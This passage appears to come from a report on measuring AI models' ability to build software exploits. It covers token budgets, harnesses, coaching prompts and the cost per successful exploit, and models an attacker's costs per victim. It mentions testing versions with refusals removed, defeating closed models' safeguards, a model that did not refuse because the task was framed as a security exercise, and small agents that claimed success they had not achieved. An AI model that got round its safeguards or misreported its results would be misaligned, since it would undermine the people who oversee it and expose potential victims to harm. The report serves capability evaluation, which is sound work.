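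Long runs also need a way to handle their history, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. AISI uses compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. In AISI's paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, this happened whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Without something similar, a budget of 50 million tokens is of little use, because the model loses access to its earlier work.

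It is hard to say how much compaction contributes by itself. *ExploitBench* comes closest to measuring this by testing GPT-5.5 in three setups. The plain harness did not manage the history, while Codex, OpenAI's tool, manages the history and also adds its own prompts. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which GPT-5.5 reached each level.

| Setup | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Code execution | Average cost per run |
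|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain harness with coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

The paper concludes that Codex saved time and money more than it added ability. That is right at the top of the scale, because GPT-5.5 ran code on only one flaw with Codex, and it had already taken control of the program's next step on that flaw in the plain harness. But with Codex it also built primitives on 20 flaws instead of 13, a sizeable gain, at a fifth of the cost. An evaluator who used only the plain harness would have underestimated the model and greatly overestimated the attacker's costs.

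A more elaborate harness can also lower the model's performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that dividing a task among several cooperating agents cut performance by 39% to 70% when the steps had to be done in order, as they do in an attack chain.

### Prompts that keep the model working

Some models stop before they have used their budget, as Opus 4.7 did in *ExploitGym*. *ExploitBench* tried to prevent this in its coached runs with three automatic messages. After 50 turns without a submission, the harness sent an instruction to submit whatever the model had. When 75% of the turns were gone, it sent an instruction to concentrate on the highest ability still within reach. If the model stopped early, it sent a request to continue. Even in runs without coaching, the prompt included an instruction not to give up.

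The messages helped GPT-5.5 and, slightly, Kimi K2.6, which reached tier 3 on three flaws instead of none. With them, Mythos Preview got past the V8 sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but ran code on 16 instead of 18. With three runs per flaw, chance could explain the drop from 18 to 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 on eight flaws instead of 16, but technical failures ended about three times as many of its runs, so the messages may not have caused the drop.

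The paper's summary suggests that features like coaching can reduce time and budget, but the paper's cost figures only weakly support this. Coached runs cost more for eight of the nine models, all except Gemini, whose runs often ended early. GPT-5.5's coached runs cost 30% more each but reached tier 3 on 69% more flaws, so the cost per flaw taken to that tier was lower. Mythos Preview's coached runs cost 46% more and led to code execution on fewer flaws. Evaluators should therefore test coaching separately for each model.

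### Repeated attempts

A model can try again within a run, or the evaluator can start a new run. In its paper, AISI let models submit up to 999 answers within a run, and success rates rose by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks outside security. On a set of academic questions, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it wasn't. This feedback made no significant difference on command-line tasks, perhaps because the model could already check much of its own work.

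An attacker with a practice copy can see whether an exploit works, so the evaluator should allow the same feedback during practice. The attacker may not have that feedback in the final attack. When the AISI researchers counted only the first or the last answer of each run without feedback, instead of any correct one, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

Starting again uses tokens that could have gone into a longer run. On the command-line tasks, one run of 10 million tokens solved 65.7% on average, while ten runs of one million each solved at least 72.0% between them. The single run did better with smaller totals, because a tenth of the budget was too little to make progress. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run even at the full 10 million.

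Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between successful runs. If an exploit takes about 30 million tokens, ten runs of five million will probably all fail, even though they use 50 million in total. Very long runs may lose this advantage over shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, mostly in programming and research, and found that late in a run, continuing scaled no better than independent attempts.

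### Expert hints and refusals

Hints can turn a failure into a success, but their effect is hard to separate from that of extra time. In Jiang and colleagues' range tests, an agent completed more than twice as many of its failed attacks when told which step had gone wrong as when given only extra turns. Those hints came from a second model, and a human expert might give better ones. GLM-5.3-Flash built a chain with 20 minutes of expert help, so a little advice may be enough, but a single case doesn't show what the model could have done alone. Evaluators should keep runs with hints separate and record the expert's time, because an attacker would have to supply it.

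Refusals also hide ability, because a model that declines a task scores zero on it whatever its skill. Developers therefore often test a version with refusals or filters switched off, or lend one to an outside evaluator. The effect on the score depends on how often the ordinary version refuses. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of *ExploitGym*'s 898 tasks and solved 54 of the other 862, or about 6%. At that rate, it would have solved about two of the tasks it refused. The loss could be much larger for a model that refuses half of all tasks.

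Testing the version without refusals shows what an attacker could do with an altered open-weight model or after defeating a closed model's safeguards. Testing the ordinary version better indicates what someone could do with the public product. Running both on the same tasks would measure how much protection the refusals provide.

### How success grows with the token budget

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Evaluators had previously seen little point in large budgets because most models soon stopped making progress. AISI and Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both gave the models a way to handle long histories. Models solved about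 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that its success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens:

success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and b is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, for a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling requires two million extra tokens per attempt, while doubling from 50 million requires another 50 million. If the line continued, a 60% success rate would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

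The line cannot continue forever, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. METR (2026), which studies how long a task AI models can complete, describes another common pattern, in which a given percentage increase in spending always raises the score by the same percentage. It adds that spending and score may have no consistent relationship. AISI also cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not measure exactly how much of the gain came from the harness.

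The formula describes a set of tasks, not a single attack. Jorgensen and colleagues argue that each task has its own curve, which stays near zero and then climbs over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average rises smoothly because each budget increase makes a few more tasks solvable. An evaluator testing only Leaf's chain should therefore expect a curve closer to a step, and ten failures at 10 million tokens would be weak evidence of what would happen at 50 million.

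The budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer ones gain more from extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks, measured by the time they take people. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

### Longer attacks need more tokens

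The same July study compared the tokens that models needed with the time a skilled person would take. It covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, and for each one it took the cheapest successful run by any model. The relationship was a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)ᵏ, with k between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

AISI gives the exponent k in a footnote, but not the constant c, and says the full analysis is forthcoming. The exponent is enough to scale up from a known case. A person would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an expert would need 80 hours for Leaf's chain, four times as long, the tokens needed would rise by a factor of between 4^0.7 = 2.6 and 4^1.0 = 4, to between 79 and 120 million. A model limited to 50 million tokens would probably fail the test, however good it was.

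This estimate is probably too low for choosing a budget, because it is based on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, and most runs need more. The data also omit tasks that needed more tokens than the cap, which may make the exponent look smaller than it is.

AISI's other figures suggest a steeper rise. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. With 50 million, they could do the same for 14-hour tasks. The budget rose 20-fold and the task length sevenfold, which implies an exponent of about 1.5. With that exponent, Leaf's chain would need about eight times as many tokens as The Last Ones, or 240 million. The footnote's examples rise even faster. It puts an hour-long task at millions of tokens and a week's work at billions, although with an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The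 relationship can show that a planned budget is far too small, but not that it is large enough.

### Where a bigger budget does not help

More tokens help most when the model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. When AISI's researchers raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 16,000 to 10 million tokens, the score rose by only 0.3 points. Raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, also added only 0.3 points, apparently because the usual budget was already large enough.

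Weak models may gain little from a larger budget, even on tasks where they can check their results. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested small models that operate a computer and raised the limit from 15 steps to 100. Most solved few or no additional tasks. They ran out of steps less often but more often claimed a success they hadn't achieved, while the cost kept rising. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined.

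The public models in *ExploitBench* also seem to have lacked ability more than budget, since many stalled with turns left. This is consistent with AISI's results, because AISI's tasks ranged so widely in difficulty that a larger budget could always help a model solve a few more, whereas each public model in *ExploitBench* tended to stop at the same step on different flaws. That step was building primitives for four models and getting past the V8 sandbox for the other four. A larger budget may also help less against a defended network than against a practice copy, because the model may not learn which of its actions raised an alarm.

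### Choosing a budget

The evaluator can find a suitable budget from the test runs themselves:

1. Run every attempt until it succeeds or reaches a generous cap, and record how many tokens each success took.
2. Plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale.
3. Check whether the curve is still rising at the cap. If it is, continue the unfinished runs with twice the budget.
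4. When the curve levels off, or the money runs out, report the cap with the result.

One set of long runs gives the whole curve, so the test doesn't need to be repeated at each budget. This assumes that a model doesn't work differently when it knows its budget is small. The power-electronics study offers some support for that assumption. In two small comparisons, it found that the enforced limit mattered but the limit stated in the task did not, and that a running count of the remaining tokens made no significant difference.

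Suppose the evaluator runs Leaf's chain 40 times instead of the ten in the original specification, because with ten runs a single success would move the success rate by ten percentage points. The evaluator starts with a cap of 50 million tokens and extends it twice.

| Tokens per run | Runs that have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 12.5 million | 2 of 40 |
| 25 million | 5 of 40 |
| 50 million | 9 of 40 |
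| 100 million | 12 of 40 |
| 200 million | 12 of 40 |

Doubling the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens added four successes, so stopping at 50 million would have understated the model's ability. The doubling from 100 to 200 million added none, which suggests a plateau but doesn't prove one. None of the 28 unfinished runs succeeded during that doubling, but the true chance of such a run succeeding could still be about 10%.

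AISI's paper uses a stricter test. It converts the gain from the last doubling of tokens to a gain per tenfold increase, and counts the curve as flat if the result is below one percentage point. By this measure, all ten models in the paper were still improving on AISI's 71 short cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. The threshold is very low, though. Each model had 355 runs, five per task, so two successes during the last doubling were enough to count as growth. For a single attack with 40 runs, even one such success exceeds the threshold, so the evaluator has to judge the curve by the number of successes and the uncertainty around it.

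The curve may also flatten while tokens remain because of a cap on turns, a time limit or a harness that handles long histories badly. Before accepting a plateau, the evaluator should read some of the failed runs and try at least one other harness. If continuing every unfinished run is too expensive, the evaluator can continue a random sample of them. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) similarly estimates how long agents need to succeed from a set of runs, only some of which continued to the end.

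Short runs are a cheaper way to compare models. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive model generations apart using 20 runs stopped at one million tokens, but they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor without showing whether it can build a particular chain.

Many published results omit the cap. Among 61 sources that AISI's researchers checked for five benchmarks outside security, 69% did not state a token limit and 93% did not state a turn limit. AISI includes the cap in one of its own results, estimating that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its test. For Leaf, the evaluator could write that 12 of 40 runs succeeded with up to 200 million tokens each,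 without hints or refusals, and that no run succeeded after its first 100 million tokens.

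## Calculating the cost of a successful exploit

An evaluator who knows the token price can also use the records of Leaf's 40 runs to calculate what the chain cost. That cost matters more than the success rate to an attacker who can retry as often as they like, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is still useful if each attempt costs a dollar.

### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* uses this example to argue that evaluators should report cost per success alongside the success rate. Dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes gives the same figure as:

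cost per success = average cost of a run ÷ success rate

In one of Irregular's tests, a leading model had to move through a network and exploit a recently disclosed flaw. The average run cost $40.18 and 4.16% of runs succeeded, which gives $965 per success. The successful runs cost $7.15 each because they stopped at the goal, while failed runs continued until they reached the limit. Reporting only the cost of a successful run would therefore have understated the cost per success by a factor of 135.

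Cost per success is an average, so an attacker who spends that much may still have no working exploit. If an attempt costs $80 and succeeds 30% of the time, the average cost per success is $267, but an attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one success must budget for seven attempts, or $560. METR describes a measure similar to this budget, the least spending that reaches a chosen score. It has no finite value if the model can never reach that score.

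The average is also of little use to an attacker who gets only one try. Irregular says its measure suits criminals who attack many systems and can tolerate failures, but suits a state group much less when a failed attempt on a particular target would alert the defenders.

### When to give up on a run

The cost per success depends on how long the evaluator lets each run continue. Let T be the amount a run would have to spend before succeeding (infinite for a run that never would), and let c be the cut-off at which the evaluator stops it. Then:

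cost per success at cut-off c = E[min(T, c)] ÷ P(T ≤ c)

A run ends when it succeeds or reaches the cut-off. The expected cost of a successful exploit is the expected spending per run divided by the probability that a run succeeds by the cut-off. If that probability is 25%, an attacker needs four runs on average and pays four times the expected spending per run.

Suppose tokens for Leaf's chain cost $0.80 per million. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that AISI paid a similar price, roughly $85 per 100 million tokens, for long runs with Anthropic's Opus models. The table applies the $0.80 price to the 40 runs. The cost of each successful run includes all the tokens up to the cut-off at which its success first appears, so it is slightly overstated.

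| Cut-off per run | Total spent | Successes | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 million tokens ($10) | $400 | 2 | $200 | $200 |
| 25 million ($20) | $780 | 5 | $156 | $127 |
| 50 million ($40) | $1,480 | 9 | $164 | $175 |
| 100 million ($80) | $2,720 | 12 | $227 | $413 |
| 200 million ($160) | $4,960 | 12 | $413 | No additional successes |

As the token cut-off increases, the cost per success first falls and then rises. With a very low cut-off, almost every run stops before it can succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the cut-off from 12.5 to 25 million tokens costs another $380 and brings three more successes, at $127 each. That is less than the previous average of $200, so the average falls. It starts to rise once an additional success costs more than the average. In the last row, the extra spending only prolongs runs that still fail.

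AISI and Irregular found a curve of the same shape on difficult tasks of their own. AISI attributes the rise to extra budget eventually going to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. It suggests calculating the cost at several cut-offs and looking for the lowest point, to avoid overestimating what an attacker would pay. For Leaf, using only the 200-million-token total would give $413, more than two and a half times the lowest figure.

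Stopping at the lowest point seems a doubtful way to get the most information about a model's capability without overspending, though AISI also presents it as one. The cheapest cut-off for Leaf is 25 million tokens, but seven of the 12 successes came later. A harder chain might have had no successes by then, and the evaluator would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't build it. Continuing runs until the success rate levels off avoids this mistake, and the evaluator can still calculate the cost at every earlier cut-off from the records.

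Which cut-off looks cheapest also depends partly on luck. One more success at 50 million tokens would have made that cut-off cheaper than 25 million. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so an evaluator with enough runs can use half of them to choose the cut-off and the other half to calculate the cost. An attacker facing a new flaw doesn't know the best cut-off in advance, so will usually pay somewhat more.

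Single runs are often cheap. AISI's runs, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns mostly cost $20 or less, though a few of the hardest tasks approached $100 per run.

### What successes and failures can prove

A successful exploit sets an upper limit on the minimum cost of building it. If an evaluator built one for $800, including failed attempts, the cheapest way to build it costs $800 or less under the same conditions. The limit still holds if someone later finds a cheaper method.

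A failed attempt sets a lower limit on the cost of an exploit only for the method used. An attacker with another model, a better harness or a short hint from an expert might succeed for a fraction of the money. Even ten careful attempts that all fail therefore cannot show that an exploit is expensive in general.

For a single method, the number of successes also limits how precisely we can estimate the average cost. Suppose ten attempts at $80 each produce three exploits. The total is $800, or about $267 per success. But the 95% range for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%, which puts the cost per success between about $120 and $1,200. With 12 successes in 40 attempts, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to about $170 to $480.

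Now suppose all ten attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The evaluator can therefore say with one-sided 95% confidence that the success rate is below 26%, and that the same method costs at least about $310 per success ($80 ÷ 0.26). That is only slightly more than the $267 calculated for three successes, so ten failures are weak evidence that a successful exploit is expensive, even with the method tried.

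More failures raise the lower limit on the cost per success slowly. After a few dozen attempts without a success, the limit is roughly a third of the total spent. For example, a hundred failures at $80 each cost $8,000 but show only that the method costs at least about $2,700 per success. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report what they spent on an unsolved task, including any tools and human help. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one the evaluator abandoned after $2.

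Published lists of costs can omit tasks that the models never solved, because those tasks have no cost per success. For example, Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gives costs for only the nine of ten tasks that models solved, so an average of those costs would leave out the hardest task.

Cost estimates based on very low success rates need the same caution. Irregular's 4.16% success rate would match one success in 24 runs. If it came from that result, the 95% confidence interval for its $965 cost per successful exploit is about $190 to $38,000.

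### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI's October 2026 study of Firefox gives the cost of both a successful and a failed attempt. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) designed the experiments to resemble the work of an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and summarise them in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information public on the release date. This included fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published in its code but not yet shipped to users.

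The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one case, it used an upcoming fix to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's defences still blocked access to the file. It then added more stages to the attack, working through crashes and dropping approaches that failed, until the page worked. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise and it did not refuse, so the estimate does not include the cost of getting round safeguards.

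Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Epoch AI also spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 figure for Firefox covers only one more exploit after that work, so comparing it with the Chrome spending doesn't show that Chrome is at least a hundred times as expensive to attack.

The Chrome result also gives only a loose lower limit. If the whole $100,000 had been spent on 100 independent $1,000 attempts, the same method would cost at least about $34,000 per success. The real limit is probably lower, since some of the money must have gone on preparation and the attempts may have failed for a shared reason. Ament and colleagues say the failure isn't strong evidence, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

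The study is weaker evidence about known flaws than its headline result suggests. Ament and colleagues write that all the attacks on "the most recent Firefox versions" combined a flaw that had a published fix with an unpublished one, which the model needed to get past Firefox's normal protections. It is somewhat unclear whether this means all six versions. The Russian news article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) says the model rediscovered and exploited the unpublished flaw in every case, using it to escape the isolated process that displays web pages.

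Each chain therefore probably combined one N-day with one zero-day. Leaf's specification permits only two named, public flaws, so none of the six chains would count as a success. The six also seem to have shared the same second flaw, so they are not independent demonstrations of chaining. If GLM-5.3 had been unable to find or use that flaw, it might have failed on all six versions.

The study still supports the narrower claim that turning the published fix into the first link, an N-day exploit, cost at most $1,000, because that sum covered both links. The cost of a chain of two N-days is harder to estimate. It should have been lower, because the model would not have had to discover the second flaw, but an attacker may often find that no suitable second flaw is public.

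Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Later versions may be more expensive to attack, since the model would need another way past the same protections. But anyone still running one of the six older versions is exposed to both flaws, which are now both N-days. An attacker could presumably build that chain for $1,000 or less, since they could learn from the second fix as well.

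### Other published costs

In Anthropic's N-day study, Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits, starting only from published fixes, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The first stage, triggering crashes with 18 of the 21 Windows flaws, cost about $2,200, or $122 per flaw. It is not entirely clear whether the $15,700 includes this stage. If it doesn't, the total cost was about $2,240 per exploit.

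This average is the cost per exploited flaw. Each flaw counted once even if all three runs at it succeeded, so the cost per successful run may have been lower. However, the average applies only to an attacker who can use any of the exploits. An attacker who needs one particular flaw may need one of the 13 that the model never exploited.

The cheapest published example is also the closest to a chain of known flaws. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome chain from two known flaws for $20.40 at the developer's prices, plus 20 minutes of human attention. At $150 an hour, those 20 minutes would cost $50, more than twice the token cost. This is a single success, so it doesn't establish what the next chain would cost. If only one such attempt in ten worked, and each used the same amount of tokens and human help, a success would take $204 in tokens and more than three hours of an expert's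 time.

OpenAI's Linux run was far larger and covered much more of the work. Help Net Security reports that the company spent $1,213,430 on it, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws its system exploited. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. The price covers finding the flaws as well as exploiting them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* notes that writing the fixes also used the paid model.

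An attacker working from N-days would not need to find the flaws or write the fixes, so $1,279 is probably too high for the exploit alone. OpenAI calls its costs a ceiling because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026). The average is also misleading for someone who wants only one exploit, because it spreads the search over 948 flaws, and that attacker would have to pay for enough of the search to find a usable one.

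In OpenAI's other runs, the price per exploit varied with the model and the target. In July, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October price was 59% lower, even though three months of fixes had made the code harder to attack. OpenAI also ran the newer system on a hardened version of Linux with fewer parts open to attack, where it built 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each.

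The hardened version had far fewer exploits, but each cost only 23% more, possibly because the system concentrates on the most promising flaws. Removing flaws would then reduce the number of successes without making the remaining ones much more expensive. Reporting only the cost per exploit would miss most of the benefit of hardening.

The table puts these figures together. Prices are for the model only.

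| Attack | Successes | Cost of each | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, Mythos Preview | 8 flaws | About $2,000 | Building exploits from published fixes |
| Chrome, GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 chain | $20.40 | Chaining two known flaws, with expert help not priced |
| Firefox, GLM-5.3 | 6 versions | About $1,000 | Using a published fix, and finding and using an unpublished flaw |
| Linux, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 exploits | About $3,090 | Finding and exploiting new flaws |
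| Linux, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 flaws | $1,279 | Finding, reproducing, exploiting and fixing new flaws |
| Hardened Linux, GPT-6 Cyber | 21 exploits | About $1,570 | Finding and exploiting new flaws |

Five of the six prices lie between $1,000 and $3,100, but they don't establish a standard price for exploits because they cover different work and different results. The Windows figure covers an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already described, while the Linux figures also cover finding the flaw. The Windows and Linux exploits give complete control of a machine to someone who already has an account on it. The Firefox attack needs only a visit to a web page, but to pass its test it only had to read a file.

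### What the published costs leave out

All these figures cover the use of the model but leave out most of the work behind the runs, including building the test machines, writing the harness, trying out prompts and discarding designs that didn't work. The $1,279 also excludes the time OpenAI's researchers spent reviewing every exploit before reporting it.

Of the studies here, only Epoch AI's Firefox study indicates how large this omission is. The six successful attacks accounted for about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 spent on Firefox, so at least 94% went on something else. Divided among the six versions, the total is about $17,000 each, excluding salaries. An attacker would not have to spend all of that again, since some of the money was presumably spent on answering research questions. But the $1,000 figure applies only to someone who already has a setup as good as Epoch AI's.

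The importance of set-up costs depends on how many exploits they serve:

average cost per exploit = cost of one more exploit + set-up cost ÷ number of exploits

If the other $94,000 in Epoch AI's figures is a set-up cost, 100 exploits would cost $1,940 each. The total is therefore the relevant figure for a group that wants to attack one target once, while a group that expects to build exploits every week should look mostly at the cost of one more. The evaluator can cover both cases by reporting the two amounts separately, along with staff hours.

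The cost of failed designs is the easiest to overlook. If an evaluator tries five harnesses and only the fifth works, the published price rarely includes the runs with the first four. Leaving them out makes sense for an attacker who can copy the fifth harness, but it underestimates the cost for one who would have to find a working design.

Running the tools can also cost money. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares security agents at fixed levels of total cost and separates model costs from tool costs. The tools may cost almost nothing for an exploit against one program, but they could cost more for a network attack that needs dozens of virtual machines for practice.

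### Whether a human expert would be cheaper

OpenAI compares its Linux costs with prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, have paid for a similar exploit. At those rates, Help Net Security reports, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what they cost. The total is unrealistic, because no contest has offered to buy 948 exploits and the price would collapse if someone tried to sell them all. A prize may also reflect how rare or useful an exploit is more than how long it took to write.

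The comparison for a single exploit is more persuasive. Even if an expert's labour cost only a tenth of the smaller prize, or $2,000, it would exceed $1,279. However, all the figures for the model come from OpenAI, which published them on 4 November, a day before announcing the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads like marketing.

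In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley reaches the opposite conclusion about The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. He estimates that one run with Mythos Preview cost about $880. Since the model finished the range in three of ten runs, he puts the cost per success at $2,900 to $3,500. He argues that a human expert would reliably finish it in one 14-hour attempt, for about $1,750 to $2,625.

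His cost estimate for the model is probably too high. He starts with the best Opus 4.6 run, which used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. Mythos Preview's price per token was five times as high, which gives $400. He then more than doubles this, because Mythos Preview got further and the later steps need more tokens. But AISI stopped every run at 100 million tokens, so Mythos Preview could not have used more than the Opus run did. At $400 per run, three successes in ten runs works out to about $1,330 per success, which is less than his estimate for a human expert.

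His estimate of the human cost may be too low. AISI's report on Mythos Preview estimates that the work would take about 20 hours, not 14, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at the same hourly rates. Neither time estimate comes from timing people on the range. Even good experts also sometimes fail, and if one in four did, the human cost per success would rise by a third.

Even with these corrections, three successes in ten runs are too few to settle the matter. At $400 per run, the 95% range for the cost per success is about $610 to $6,000, which includes every estimate for the human. The $400 also assumes that Mythos Preview used the same mix of token types as Opus 4.6, and the mix can greatly affect the cost. Crosley describes an estimate of $12,500 per Mythos Preview run, which prices all 100 million tokens as text the model writes. He points out that this is an upper limit, since text the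 model reads is priced lower for most models. The same method would put an Opus run at $2,500, about 29 times what AISI paid. Evaluators should therefore use the amount billed wherever they can.

Bowley was right that in April the model had no clear price advantage on this range, but later results have weakened his case. The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, which at $400 per run would be about $670 per success. On the harder Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168. At Bowley's hourly rates, $168 would pay for 53 to 81 minutes of an expert's time.

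## How an attacker's costs differ from an evaluator's

Building an exploit is only part of the cost of an attack, because an exploit is worth little to a criminal until it works on someone else's machine. Attackers have expenses that tests leave out, but they can also save money in ways that evaluators can't.

| Difference | Effect on the attacker's cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable targets | Raises it | Counts of exposed machines, but no prices |
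| Adapting the exploit to each target | Raises it | One small test and a few single cases |
| Delivering the exploit | Raises it | None from exploit tests |
| Getting it right in few tries | Raises it | Reliability on practice copies |
| Avoiding detection | Raises it | A few experiments with automatic defenders |
| Turning access into money | Raises it | A few prices, and opinion |
| Risk of arrest | Raises it | Opinion |
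| Choosing the easiest flaw or target | Lowers it | The spread of results in laboratory tests |
| Spreading one exploit over many victims | Lowers it | Arithmetic, if the success rate is known |
| Adding human skill | Lowers it | Single cases |
| Using stolen model access | Lowers it | Opinion |
| Skipping controls | Lowers it | One evaluator's total spending |

### The cost per victim

A simple model combines these costs:

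cost per victim = fixed cost ÷ number of victims + cost per target ÷ success rate per target

The fixed cost is what the attacker pays once, mainly to build the exploit. The cost per target is what the attacker pays to find and attack one more machine. The success rate per target is the share of attacked machines that the attacker takes over.

Suppose the fixed cost is $2,000, each target costs $5, and 2% of attacks succeed. An attacker with 1,000 targets can expect 20 victims at $350 each, made up of $100 in fixed costs and $250 for targets. An attacker with only ten targets can expect 0.2 victims, which raises the fixed cost per expected victim to $10,000 and the total to $10,250. This attacker actually spends $2,050 and has an 82% chance of getting no victims.

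Cheaper exploits help the attacker with fewer targets much more. If a model cuts the fixed cost to $200, the cost per victim falls by 88% to $1,250 for the attacker with ten targets, and by 26% to $260 for the one with 1,000. Doubling the success rate per target would halve the cost per victim for both.

Current tests measure only part of the fixed cost. The $2,000 is close to what Anthropic paid per Windows exploit, but the $5 and the 2% are invented. A test's success rate can't replace the 2%, which is the success rate per target. The test's rate is the share of runs in which a model builds an exploit, which affects the fixed cost. For Leaf, the success rate per target would be 2% if 10% of recipients opened the file, 40% of those had not installed the fixes, and the exploit worked on half of that 40% (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5).

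The missing number is also hard to get from real attacks. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws, made public in October 2026, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that the internet company Cloudflare soon saw millions of attempts to exploit them, but that nobody knew whether any had succeeded against a real organisation. Many of the attempts may not have been attacks. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, reports that about a third of some 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws were labelled by their senders as defensive checks. Dividing known victims by attempts would therefore give a meaningless success rate.

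### Finding targets and adapting the exploit

An attacker can probably find machines that might be vulnerable cheaply when the flaw is in a common web technology. About a week after the PHP fixes came out, the scanning company Censys counted 32.5 million services that reported a vulnerable version and 11.2 million that reported a fixed one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). More than 60 million others did not report a version.

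Finding machines that are actually vulnerable is harder. Cybernews notes that Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the version number, so some machines that look vulnerable are safe, and attacking them wastes effort. Attackers also need to know the exact version and build to gain control of a server, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, and many administrators hid their version numbers after the disclosure.

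Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* provides the most direct evidence on adaptation. It tested whether five models could adapt a working exploit to another deployment, a realistic wiki site. Each model had to retrieve a secret from its own isolated copy of the site using only web requests.

| Model | Result | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
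| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Worked only on its local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |

The two successful models each spent at least $100 on one new deployment. An evaluator who stops at the first working exploit leaves out this cost.

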